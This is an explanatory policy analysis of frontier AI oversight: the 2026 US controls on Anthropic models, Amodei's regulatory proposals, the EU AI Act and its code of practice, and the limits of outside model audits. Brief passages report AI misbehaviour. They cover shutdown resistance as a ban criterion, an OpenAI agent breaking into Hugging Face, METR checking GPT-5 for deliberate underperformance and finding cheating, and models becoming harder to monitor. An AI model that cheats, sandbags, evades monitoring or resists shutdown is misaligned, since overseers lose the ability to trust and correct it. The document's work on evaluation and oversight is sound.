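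Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). A source familiar with the company told Fortune that Anthropic was given 90 minutes to withdraw its newest model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat.

The order barred only foreign nationals, but Kahn (2026) reported that night in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that Anthropic had cut off everyone, including Americans. Anthropic probably had no quick way to check its customers' nationality, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other developers to consider whether they needed one.

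The only publicly known evidence is one reported bypass, and the company disputed its severity. CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision, although its head held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including the investor David Sacks, the White House chief of staff, the Treasury Secretary and several business leaders. The Treasury Secretary and the chief of staff later pressed the Commerce Department to help Anthropic reopen access. The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* examined it, so outsiders could not tell what finding it was based on.

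The administration also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and then approved it. Transformer reports that CAISI again played only a peripheral role. The evidence that prompted the delay is even less clear than in Anthropic's case. For a few weeks, the United States had something like an approval system, but without a published standard, a deadline or a right of appeal.

The Anthropic controls lasted 18 days and a provisional order under section 8 can last 45, so section 8 would not necessarily have made the order shorter. It would have required the government to state its reasons and its conditions for lifting the order. A single narrow bypass also might not have counted as an imminent catastrophe. The bill makes section 8 the only way a federal official can restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which appears to be a response to the events of June. An official could still avoid section 8 by citing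 another ground, such as foreign espionage.

### Amodei's plan and the replies

Five months after the controls ended, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei asked Congress to give the government a permanent power to block models. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, both set out the plan's five parts:

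1. Companies assess the risks of each new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or private bodies they license, test every frontier model. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Outside evaluators work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee, much as supervisors do at banks.
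4. A company waits, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build later ones.
5. An agency such as CAISI sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that go with them, and blocks models that cross a threshold without those safeguards.

This goes well beyond section 8, because the government could act on an "unacceptable" risk without having to call it imminent. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for such decisions, to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". That phrase fairly describes what Anthropic went through in June. He also wants states to still be able to pass stricter laws.

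Anthropic has voluntarily adopted some of these measures. It now waits 14 days before letting a new model do research to improve later ones, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposes for the law. It also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". He argues that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of such rules, while companies that make many small custom models can't. Amodei replies that the rules he supports fall entirely or mostly on frontier companies. Whether that is true depends on the threshold. Hot Air reproduces a claim that sample legislation Anthropic circulated in Congress sets the threshold at 10^25 operations, about 1%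 of what today's leading models use. If so, Sacks has a point about the draft, and Congress could address his objection by using the 10^26 figure that the states already use.

Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* collects several of their replies. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said the proposed waiting periods were too short and nothing in the plan would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argued that approving models case by case is bound to fail, because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably tell how dangerous a model will be. They said companies might then "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval".

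Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports most of the plan, asks in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* who would decide what goes into a risk assessment and whether it is good enough. He notes that Anthropic already keeps one framework for California's law and another that it treats as the real one. He also thinks companies that promised evaluators employee-like access have not fully provided it, partly to protect trade secrets.

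Charlie Bullock of LawAI agrees with many of the proposals but says Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted only one federal bill, an industry draft of October 2026. The draft would have displaced some state laws and let the government block a model only for imminent catastrophic harm, a limit Amodei now wants to remove. Bullock suggests writing the bill the essay describes and seeing whether Anthropic supports it. This test would take little effort, and the next Congress could run it early in 2027.

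Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders answered Amodei by pointing to their bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until there is a federal agency to oversee it. The bill would ban a level of capability rather than certain uses of AI, as the European Union does.

A ban like this still requires evaluations to determine whether a model is prohibited. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when a human tries to shut the model down. Companies already use AI to speed up their research, and an OpenAI agent has broken into Hugging Face. If a court required a model to meet only one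 or two of the criteria, it might find that the ban covers models now in use.

Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill that would ban models capable of improving themselves until federal safeguards exist. It would also make it a crime for employees to deploy unauthorised systems or disable safeguards. Under most of the other proposals the company pays a fine, so criminal liability would give engineers a much stronger personal reason to refuse an order to do either.

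President Trump would probably veto any strong bill. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin writes that overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. He doubts that strict rules could win that many votes, but sees signs that kill switches might.

### Should a government agency decide?

A public agency's budget doesn't depend on whether the developer likes the result. But the government has its own conflict of interest, because it also buys AI. A company that had given up a Pentagon contract, as Anthropic did, would be in an awkward position if it needed the same government's permission to sell to everyone else. An intelligence agency might also be reluctant to restrict a model that finds flaws in foreign software.

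Secrecy is a better reason for the government to do the testing. To judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon is dangerous, a tester has to know the right answer, which is classified. Private firms can hire people with security clearances, but the Energy Department already has the experts and the laboratories. This supports government testing more than government approval, because the department could remove the classified parts of its findings, pass the rest to a verifier, and leave the decision to someone else.

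Only a government can bind every company. Stanton quotes Amodei, who argues that a single company that doesn't take precautions could endanger the public, even if Anthropic and most of its rivals do. A voluntary scheme cannot compel that company to take them, and neither can an auditor whose advice it can ignore.

The main practical objection is that the government isn't ready to test models because CAISI is so small. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner goes further, arguing that nobody could run the tests because they don't exist yet. Testers can learn a lot by attacking a model, but they can't tell when they have done enough to call it safe. The article concludes that competing private verifiers should develop the science.

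If the tests don't exist, however, a private verifier can't run them either. Private firms may develop them sooner because they can pay more, but a law could let firms develop the tests and still give the final decision to an agency. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found much the same gap in a plan that OpenAI published in June. Most of what that plan needs has yet to be built, and much of the work falls to policymakers, although its evaluator could not block a release. Anthropic's plan of the same month, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government block models, so even more would have to be built.

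Another objection to government testing is delay. Sacks calls such testing a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reproduces remarks in which he predicts that models would wait for testing, as new aircraft and medicines do for years, and that China would win.

A short legal deadline would prevent approval from taking years, which would be ruinous in a field where Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June and Mythos 5.1 in September. Even a 30-day review would take up about a third of that interval. China also requires approval, yet Hot Air, which opposes Amodei's plan, quotes a report that Chinese laboratories released new flagship models nearly every month this year. This doesn't prove that approval is harmless, since China's rules cover public services and not training,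 but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that any mandatory check would make a country fall behind.

Political misuse is the objection with the most evidence. In June, officials used a secret order to shut down the products of a company the administration disliked, and the government's own testers had little say. Masnick points out that venture capitalists who had warned that President Biden would kill powerful models cheered when President Trump stopped these products. China's system shows how a safety check can also become a way to control what people read.

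Supporters of a statute can answer that all this happened without one. The government already had the power to stop a model, and a law could make it give reasons, meet a standard and defend its decision in court. This is a strong argument for something like section 8, but a weaker one for requiring approval for every release, because a company that needs permission several times a year has to stay on good terms with whoever grants it and may never dare to sue. An approval law would need narrow criteria, such as a fixed list of weapons and hacking risks, and probably an agency whose head the president can't dismiss at will.

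### Larkfield asks for permission

Suppose the Risk Evaluation Act is in force when Larkfield gets its borderline hacking result. The Energy Department has the model's weights, runs its own tests, and reports that the model exceeds Larkfield's threshold. Larkfield can still launch in three weeks because it took part. If it had refused and launched anyway, it would owe at least $365 million a year, or about 9% of last year's revenue.

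Under an approval law, the agency would decide whether Larkfield could launch the model. The agency would also set the threshold, so the company couldn't change it before launch, and a doubtful result would normally count against the company. If the agency took 30 days to approve the model, the launch would be delayed by nine days. If the law treated a missed deadline as approval and the agency had too few hacking experts to finish in time, the model would go on sale with a government licence even though the same question remained unanswered.

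If only the two stopping powers were in force, the launch would almost certainly go ahead. The Commerce Secretary would have to show that a catastrophe was imminent, using a score that could also support the opposite conclusion. Homeland Security could not act until an incident occurred. Suppose a criminal then used the model to shut down a hospital, and ten patients died. The Kill Switch Act covers deaths from conduct that the developer did not intend, and Larkfield did not intend this attack. But its lawyers could argue that the model had followed a user's instructions, as Larkfield built it to do.

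## The European Union's combination of bans, self-assessment and outside assessment

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, assigns different checks to different kinds of AI, whereas the FRONTIER Act would apply several kinds of check to the same few companies. The EU law bans some practices, lets most companies certify their own products, and requires an accredited outside body to assess a few products. It also empowers the European Commission, the EU's executive, to test general-purpose models itself.

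A system's "provider" is the company that develops it or sells it under its own name. Under the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), providers based outside the EU must comply if they put a system or a general-purpose model on the EU market. The Act therefore applies to OpenAI and Anthropic as well as to France's Mistral.

| Kind of AI | What the Act requires | Who judges | Applies from |
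|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Nobody may sell or use them | Regulators and courts, usually afterwards | February 2, 2025, with two more bans from December 2, 2026 |
| Most high-risk uses, such as ranking job applicants | Standards for data, documentation, accuracy and human oversight | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk biometric systems | The same standards | The provider or an accredited outside body | December 2, 2027 |
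| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | The same standards, alongside the product's own safety law | Whoever the product law names, often an outside body | August 2, 2028 |
| The most capable general-purpose models | Evaluating the model and reducing large-scale risks | The provider, with outside evaluators under a voluntary code; the Commission can check | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

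Some of these dates come from the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments known as the "digital omnibus", which took effect on July 27, 2026.

### Two bans and their exceptions

Article 5 of the Act now lists ten prohibited practices, including social scoring and manipulation that causes significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to *Chapter II*, an online guide to the Act. For a large company, that limit is far above the $3 million that Illinois can seek for a repeated violation.

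One ban stops police from using live facial recognition in public places, for example to scan the crowd at a railway station. Police may still use it to look for a kidnapping victim or a missing person, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain serious crimes. These crimes must carry a prison sentence of at least four years, as INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* explains. The country must also have passed a law allowing such searches, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve each one in advance. Running the same software on recorded video is a high-risk use but can be legal.

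A newer ban, in force since December 2, 2026, covers AI that makes realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. In January, the Commission had opened an investigation into X after manipulated sexual images made with its Grok tool appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That investigation relies on another law, the Digital Services Act. Under the ban, a provider may not sell a system whose purpose is to make such images, or one that predictably makes them and lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks the ban only by using a system to make such images. The ban does not cover cartoons, images of people who cannot be identified, or edits that leave a person no more exposed than before.

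The guide describes Article 5 as having no "compliance route", meaning that no assessment or paperwork can make a banned practice lawful. That is true of an app whose only purpose is to undress people in photographs, but a general image generator can stay on sale if its safeguards are good enough, and somebody has to judge whether they are. Regulators can therefore avoid evaluation only when what is banned is easy to recognise. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment.

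### A hiring tool and a face-recognition system

Suppose a company sells a program that ranks job applications. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and *Risk classification*, a compliance guide, places CV screening under employment. A provider may sometimes decide that a listed system poses no significant risk, if it documents its reasons and registers the system. It cannot use this exception for a program that profiles applicants.

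The provider must manage the system's risks, check its training data for bias, keep logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Under Article 43 it then assesses itself, using a procedure called internal control, which Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces. The provider:

1. verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements
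2. examines its own technical documentation to decide whether the program does too
3. verifies that the way it designed the program, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match that documentation

The company signs a declaration, puts the CE mark on the program, and enters it in an EU database. No outsider has to look at the program before it goes on sale. A national regulator can later demand the documentation and order the company to fix or withdraw the program. The company also risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

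The European law sets much broader requirements than New York City's law on hiring software, but it leaves providers to decide whether they have met them, while New York requires an outside audit.

Suppose another company sells software that identifies people in recorded video by their faces. Biometric systems like this are the only ones on the Annex III list that may need assessment by a "notified body", an outside body that a national authority has approved for the work and reported to the Commission. The provider's options depend on harmonised standards, which are official technical specifications for meeting the Act's requirements. According to the European Commission's *Article 43*, a provider that has fully applied these standards can choose between internal control and a notified body. If the standards don't exist, or the provider has applied only some of them, it must normally use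 a notified body.

The notified body examines the provider's quality management and technical documentation. It can ask for the training data and run its own tests. If it refuses a certificate, the provider cannot sell the system. If the fault lies in the training data, the provider must retrain the system before applying again. The notified body therefore assesses adequacy and has a veto, a power no verifier would have under the FRONTIER Act.

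The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body. But if the buyer is a police force or an immigration authority, the public regulator takes the notified body's place, as *Article 43 conformity assessment* sets out. The same face-recognition software could therefore be assessed by a private body, a public one or only the provider itself, depending on the standards and the customer.

The omnibus adds a promising variation. The Commission's AI Office now supervises systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and systems that form part of the largest online platforms. When one of these needs an outside assessment, the Commission entrusts the work to a notified body acting on its behalf. The provider still pays, but the Commission can take the work away from a body that does it badly. This resembles the Gujarat experiment with pollution auditors,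 except that in Gujarat a central fund paid the auditors. The arrangement will probably cover few systems, since it applies only where the Act already requires an outside assessment.

### Why most providers may assess themselves

The Act's preamble gives a practical reason for self-assessment. Professional certifiers have experience with product safety, such as checking that a lift won't fall, but little with the harms that a hiring or credit-scoring program can cause. The legislators therefore limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase". The Commission can extend it to the other areas on the list without a new act of parliament, after considering how well self-assessment has worked and whether there are enough notified bodies.

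AI inside regulated products follows a different rule because outside assessment already exists for such products. A notified body that checks a medical device, for instance, also checks the device's AI against the Act. The omnibus clarifies that adding AI does not by itself force a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. The manufacturer may rely on standards instead if the product's own law allows it and the manufacturer also applies standards covering all the Act's AI requirements.

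Whether a system needs outside assessment depends less on how much harm it could do than on where Europe already had qualified assessors. A hiring program that wrongly rejects thousands of people can do more damage than a mediocre emotion-recognition product, yet only the second may need outside assessment. This arrangement is defensible as a starting point, because a certificate from a body that doesn't understand the product is worth little, but it is harder to defend if it becomes permanent.

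### The duty to evaluate general-purpose models

General-purpose models come under separate rules. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. This threshold is a tenth of the American one for a frontier model. The independent experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the extra duties. They warned that hundreds of models could exceed the threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to update it.

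Article 55 requires these companies to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including attacks that look for weaknesses. They must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. These duties are binding, but Article 55 does not require an outside evaluator, and the preamble allows either internal or independent testing.

The details are in the European Commission's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires more than the American state laws in several ways. Signatories must assess the risk of large-scale hacking even when a human directs the attack. They must report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days, even if no one was hurt. They must give the AI Office their frameworks and model reports without redactions, except those required by national security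 law. The model reports must include at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant evaluation, so that officials can check more than the score.

Signatories also have to review their frameworks at least once a year. In this review, the company itself judges whether it followed its framework and whether the framework is good enough, which are the questions that a compliance auditor and an adequacy assessor would ask.

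The company also decides whether a model's risks are acceptable and promises not to release the model if they aren't. The decision must include a safety margin for uncertainty, such as the chance that the company's tests underestimated the model. The code does not set the size of the margin, but a company can no longer treat every doubtful result as a pass without explaining why.

### When the code calls for outsiders

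For each systemic risk, a signatory must have both its own staff and qualified independent evaluators test the model. The evaluators need expertise in the risk, good information security, and a confidentiality agreement if they will see commercial secrets. The signatory chooses them, explains its choice to the AI Office, and gives them adequate access and time. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

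Under one of two exceptions, a company may go without outside evaluators if it looked early for qualified ones, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

It may also skip them if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and must pose no materially different danger. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, Siméon Campos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this clause "pretty broad ranging". The talk gives the example of a developer that trains three models of different sizes at once. If the developer shows that the largest is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it can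 skip much of the work on those two.

That seems sensible, since outsiders would learn little from testing a weaker copy of a model they have just tested. But outsiders need not have evaluated the reference model. Any model that was on the market before the code came out can serve as the reference, as long as nobody has reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. This loophole shrinks as models improve, because a new flagship will usually beat the old reference model on the benchmarks.

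After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This would let researchers check a company's claims even if its chosen evaluator was too lenient, although the "similarly safe" exception applies here too.

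### Signing and refusing

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta still has to comply with Article 55. A company that has not signed the code must show the Commission that it has other adequate means of complying. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests comparing those means with the code, and warns that such companies may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Meta could argue that good internal testing is enough, but it would have to persuade the Commission without an agreed text to cite.

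The omnibus describes the code as having "limited legal effect", because a company that signs and follows it does not gain a legal presumption that it has complied with the Act. The omnibus also removed the Commission's power to formally approve the code and give it general validity across the EU, which was one way the voluntary code could have become legally binding on companies like Meta.

### The Commission's own evaluations

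The Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself either to establish whether a company has complied, when the company's answers to its questions are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after its panel of independent scientists warns of one. It can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code.

If the Commission finds a problem, it can order the company to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company, including for refusing access, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but a company does not have to wait for an evaluation or approval.

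These powers fall between those in the American proposals. The Commission can compel access, which CAISI cannot, and it doesn't have to show that a catastrophe is imminent, whereas the Commerce Secretary would have to under the FRONTIER Act. But developers don't need permission to release a model, so it stays on the market if the Commission is too busy to act.

### The first months of enforcement

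The Commission gained these enforcement powers on August 2, 2026, and the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. The AI Office asked the makers of some of the most advanced models about safety, security and independent external evaluations. It sent other requests to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

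*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about their recent safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. By early December the Commission had apparently not followed up with an evaluation, a recall or a fine.

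Four months is a short time for a regulator to build a case, and questions about incidents are a reasonable start. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years". The Commission is also under political pressure. President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price" when the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

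The Commission's evaluation unit had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the chairs and vice-chairs of the code's safety chapter had called for a safety unit of 100, with faster hiring and better pay. The AI Office can also draw on a lead scientific adviser from Oxford and a panel of 60 independent experts, as The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports, and it has opened a channel for whistleblowers. These resources will help the office find problems, but it will still need permanent staff to run its own tests on several companies' models at once.

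### Late standards and scarce assessors

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the omnibus delayed them by 16 months for the Annex III uses. The legislators attributed the delay to late standards, national authorities and arrangements for assessing systems. They also conceded that the burden on companies was heavier than expected. When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus up to €7,500 for verification.

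The shortages of standards and notified bodies make each other worse. A company selling biometric software can assess itself only if it has standards to apply, so with late standards, more companies would have needed a notified body when few existed. Missing standards also weaken self-assessment, because the company has to decide both what "appropriate" accuracy means and whether its system achieves it.

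The omnibus is meant to increase the supply of assessors. Bodies that already check products such as medical devices may temporarily assess the AI in them if they have shown certain kinds of competence, but they must apply for full approval by January 28, 2028. A body seeking approval under both the AI Act and a product law can file one application if the product law allows it. Small and medium-sized companies also get simpler paperwork. These changes are sensible, but they don't add experts in hiring software or credit scoring.

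The delay also lets more high-risk systems avoid the rules at first, because a system already on the market when the rules begin does not have to meet them until its maker significantly changes the design. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore remain unassessed for years. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

### Disputes over outside evaluation

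Critics on both sides object to the code. An early draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by evaluators such as the AI Office and third parties, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The final text keeps independent testing but adds the two exceptions and lets the company choose the evaluator.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the drafts of the code went far beyond existing norms by asking companies to give evaluators time, engineering support and "non-restrictive" access. It preferred to recognise a variety of approaches. The final code requires "adequate" access, which gives companies more room to protect their models but also more room to argue over what is adequate. The appeal to existing norms is weak because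 the companies had largely set those norms themselves.

In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several civil society groups, researchers and members of the European Parliament make the more serious criticism that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, for example on evaluation results and computing use. The chairs and vice-chairs call the safety chapter the best framework of its kind in the world, but they also wanted a much larger AI Office to enforce it. The two positions are compatible, since the code gives officials far more to read than California's law does, but its value depends on whether anyone has time to check that material.

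### Larkfield launches in Europe

Larkfield plans to sell its new model in Europe and has signed the code's safety chapter. Its borderline hacking result clearly counts this time, because the code covers models that help human attackers. Larkfield must also allow for the uncertainty in its test. It could still set a small safety margin and call the risk acceptable, but it would have to justify that in a report to the AI Office.

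The model outperforms everything Larkfield has sold before, so it doesn't qualify as "similarly safe". Larkfield also can't use the exception for a failed search if it never looked for outside evaluators. If it hires some today and gives them 20 business days, they will finish about a week after the planned launch, so a company that takes the code seriously would delay the launch.

Suppose Larkfield launches on time anyway. The AI Office would receive the report that day. The report could come up to 15 business days later if the Office thinks Larkfield is acting in good faith and gets an interim version at once. Officials could then ask questions, test the model and order Larkfield to withdraw it. The maximum fine would be about $120 million, or 3% of last year's revenue. This could take months, and the model would stay on sale in the meantime.

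If Larkfield had refused to sign, it could have launched relying on its own staff instead of outside evaluators. It would then have had to persuade the Commission that its single borderline test met the state of the art, while its rivals submitted outside evaluations.

Larkfield could also postpone only the European launch and release the model in the United States on schedule. European customers would have to wait, but a criminal with an American account could still use the model to attack a hospital in Lyon.

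## What an outside evaluation can establish

Laws that call for outside evaluation assume that evaluators can find out something reliable. The EU's code of practice suggests giving independent evaluators at least 20 business days with a model. What they learn in that time depends on what the company lets them see and how good their tests are. Who chose and paid them also affects how frankly they report it.

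### What each kind of access reveals

An evaluator with "black-box" access can send a model requests and read its answers, much as a customer does. If the evaluator asks the model to break into a copy of a hospital's booking system and the model succeeds, it has that ability, regardless of what the company has documented. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least this much access, because it gives concrete evidence about the particular system. Black-box tests are also easy to repeat.

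A failed attempt is harder to interpret because the model may be unable to do the task, a safeguard may have stopped it, or the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors should be able to examine a model's inner workings and information about how the company built and tested it, as well as query the model. They also argued that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditor had.

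Testing a version of the model without safeguards helps to show whether the model is unable to do a task or refuses to do it. Suppose this version completes 60 out of 100 hacking tasks and the public version completes two. The model has the ability and the safeguards are holding most of it back, so the evaluator should spend the remaining time attacking the safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing such versions to find out how bad things could get if the safeguards fail. Safeguards do sometimes fail. Anthropic relies on classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers, to guard against chemical and biological misuse. In August 2026 it disclosed an eleven-month gap in these classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

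"White-box" access includes the model's weights. With these, evaluators can calculate which changes to a prompt make a forbidden answer more likely, which is much faster than guessing. They can also train the model briefly on a few examples of a dangerous task. If its score jumps, the model probably already had the ability and earlier tests missed it.

Some evaluators get intermediate access, such as to the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In 2025 the nonprofit METR used AI to review GPT-5's reasoning during tests. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. Through the review, METR also found many instances of cheating that the scores alone might not have revealed.

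With access to company records and staff, an outside evaluator can learn things that no test of the model can reveal. The evaluator can check test logs to see whether the company ran an evaluation twelve times and published the best result, look for undisclosed training runs in computing records, and ask staff who really decides whether to delay a launch. Brundage and colleagues warn that without such information an auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company. The auditor might approve a well-guarded public chatbot without examining an internal version that has wider permissions. The company might also give the chatbot a new tool a week after the audit, making the findings out of date.

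Giving evaluators deeper access also gives thieves another way in. According to METR's *Updates*, attackers in 2026 stole a key that METR used to access public models and later probed METR's systems, though METR believes they got nothing sensitive. Evaluators can reduce the risk by working on company premises or company laptops. Brundage and colleagues also describe a system that lets an evaluator run private tests on a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried it, but only on small models not in commercial use.

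### Levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels because "we audited the company" could mean anything from three weeks of queries to years of inspections.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it should catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months of queries to several versions of one system, and some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, and glaring gaps in documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, and any deliberate concealment |
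| 2, moderate | Months of partial access to the models' workings, plus test logs, computing records and interviews | Sloppy safety work, selective reporting, and gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud, and problems in areas nobody sampled |
| 3, high | Several years of full access to models, decisions and relevant messages, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large hidden training runs | Deception that reaches the monitoring equipment itself |
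| 4, very high | Continuous checks of hardware, several independent teams, and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Tricks that nobody designing the checks has thought of |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought the first could be achieved immediately and expected the second to be ready by about the middle of the year. They thought the third would be very difficult and the fourth was infeasible. At the end of 2025 most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user, so even the first level would have been an improvement for them.

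Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they have an interest in more auditing. Even so, they acknowledge in the table that auditors at the first two levels have to assume the company isn't actively deceiving them. METR made a similar admission about its review of an Anthropic risk report in 2025, saying that its practices would not hold up against a developer that tried to game them.

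The demand for mandatory audits comes largely from people who don't trust companies to evaluate themselves. Current audits can catch a company that is careless or exaggerates, but probably not one that deliberately cheats. Cheating would have to be exposed in another way, such as by a whistleblower or through a subpoena.

### METR at Anthropic

The most ambitious outside investigation so far examined a question that Anthropic had already answered itself. In its August 2026 risk report, the company considered whether AI was speeding up its own research, which could lead to dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared for them. Anthropic reported that its models' capabilities were growing faster than linearly but had not reached its threshold, which *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

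METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. On November 5, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Long extracts appear in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on the computing used in training, internal surveys, and documents on research that AI had done by itself. It also held about 15 interviews, and two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met METR's team frequently. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

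METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The public version of its report relies mainly on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. That index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but stressed how uncertain that number was.

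METR could not have reached these conclusions from public information. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. Mowshowitz thinks that someone looking only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old pace. METR also used the computing figures to rule out the obvious alternative explanation, that Anthropic had been increasing its training compute faster than before.

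*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that staff who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because they came from quick Slack polls and because one person's speed is not the company's. In May, METR (2026) had also reviewed the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because of problems with a staff survey's sample size and wording. That review was a kind of adequacy assessment, and METR published it although it was unfavourable.

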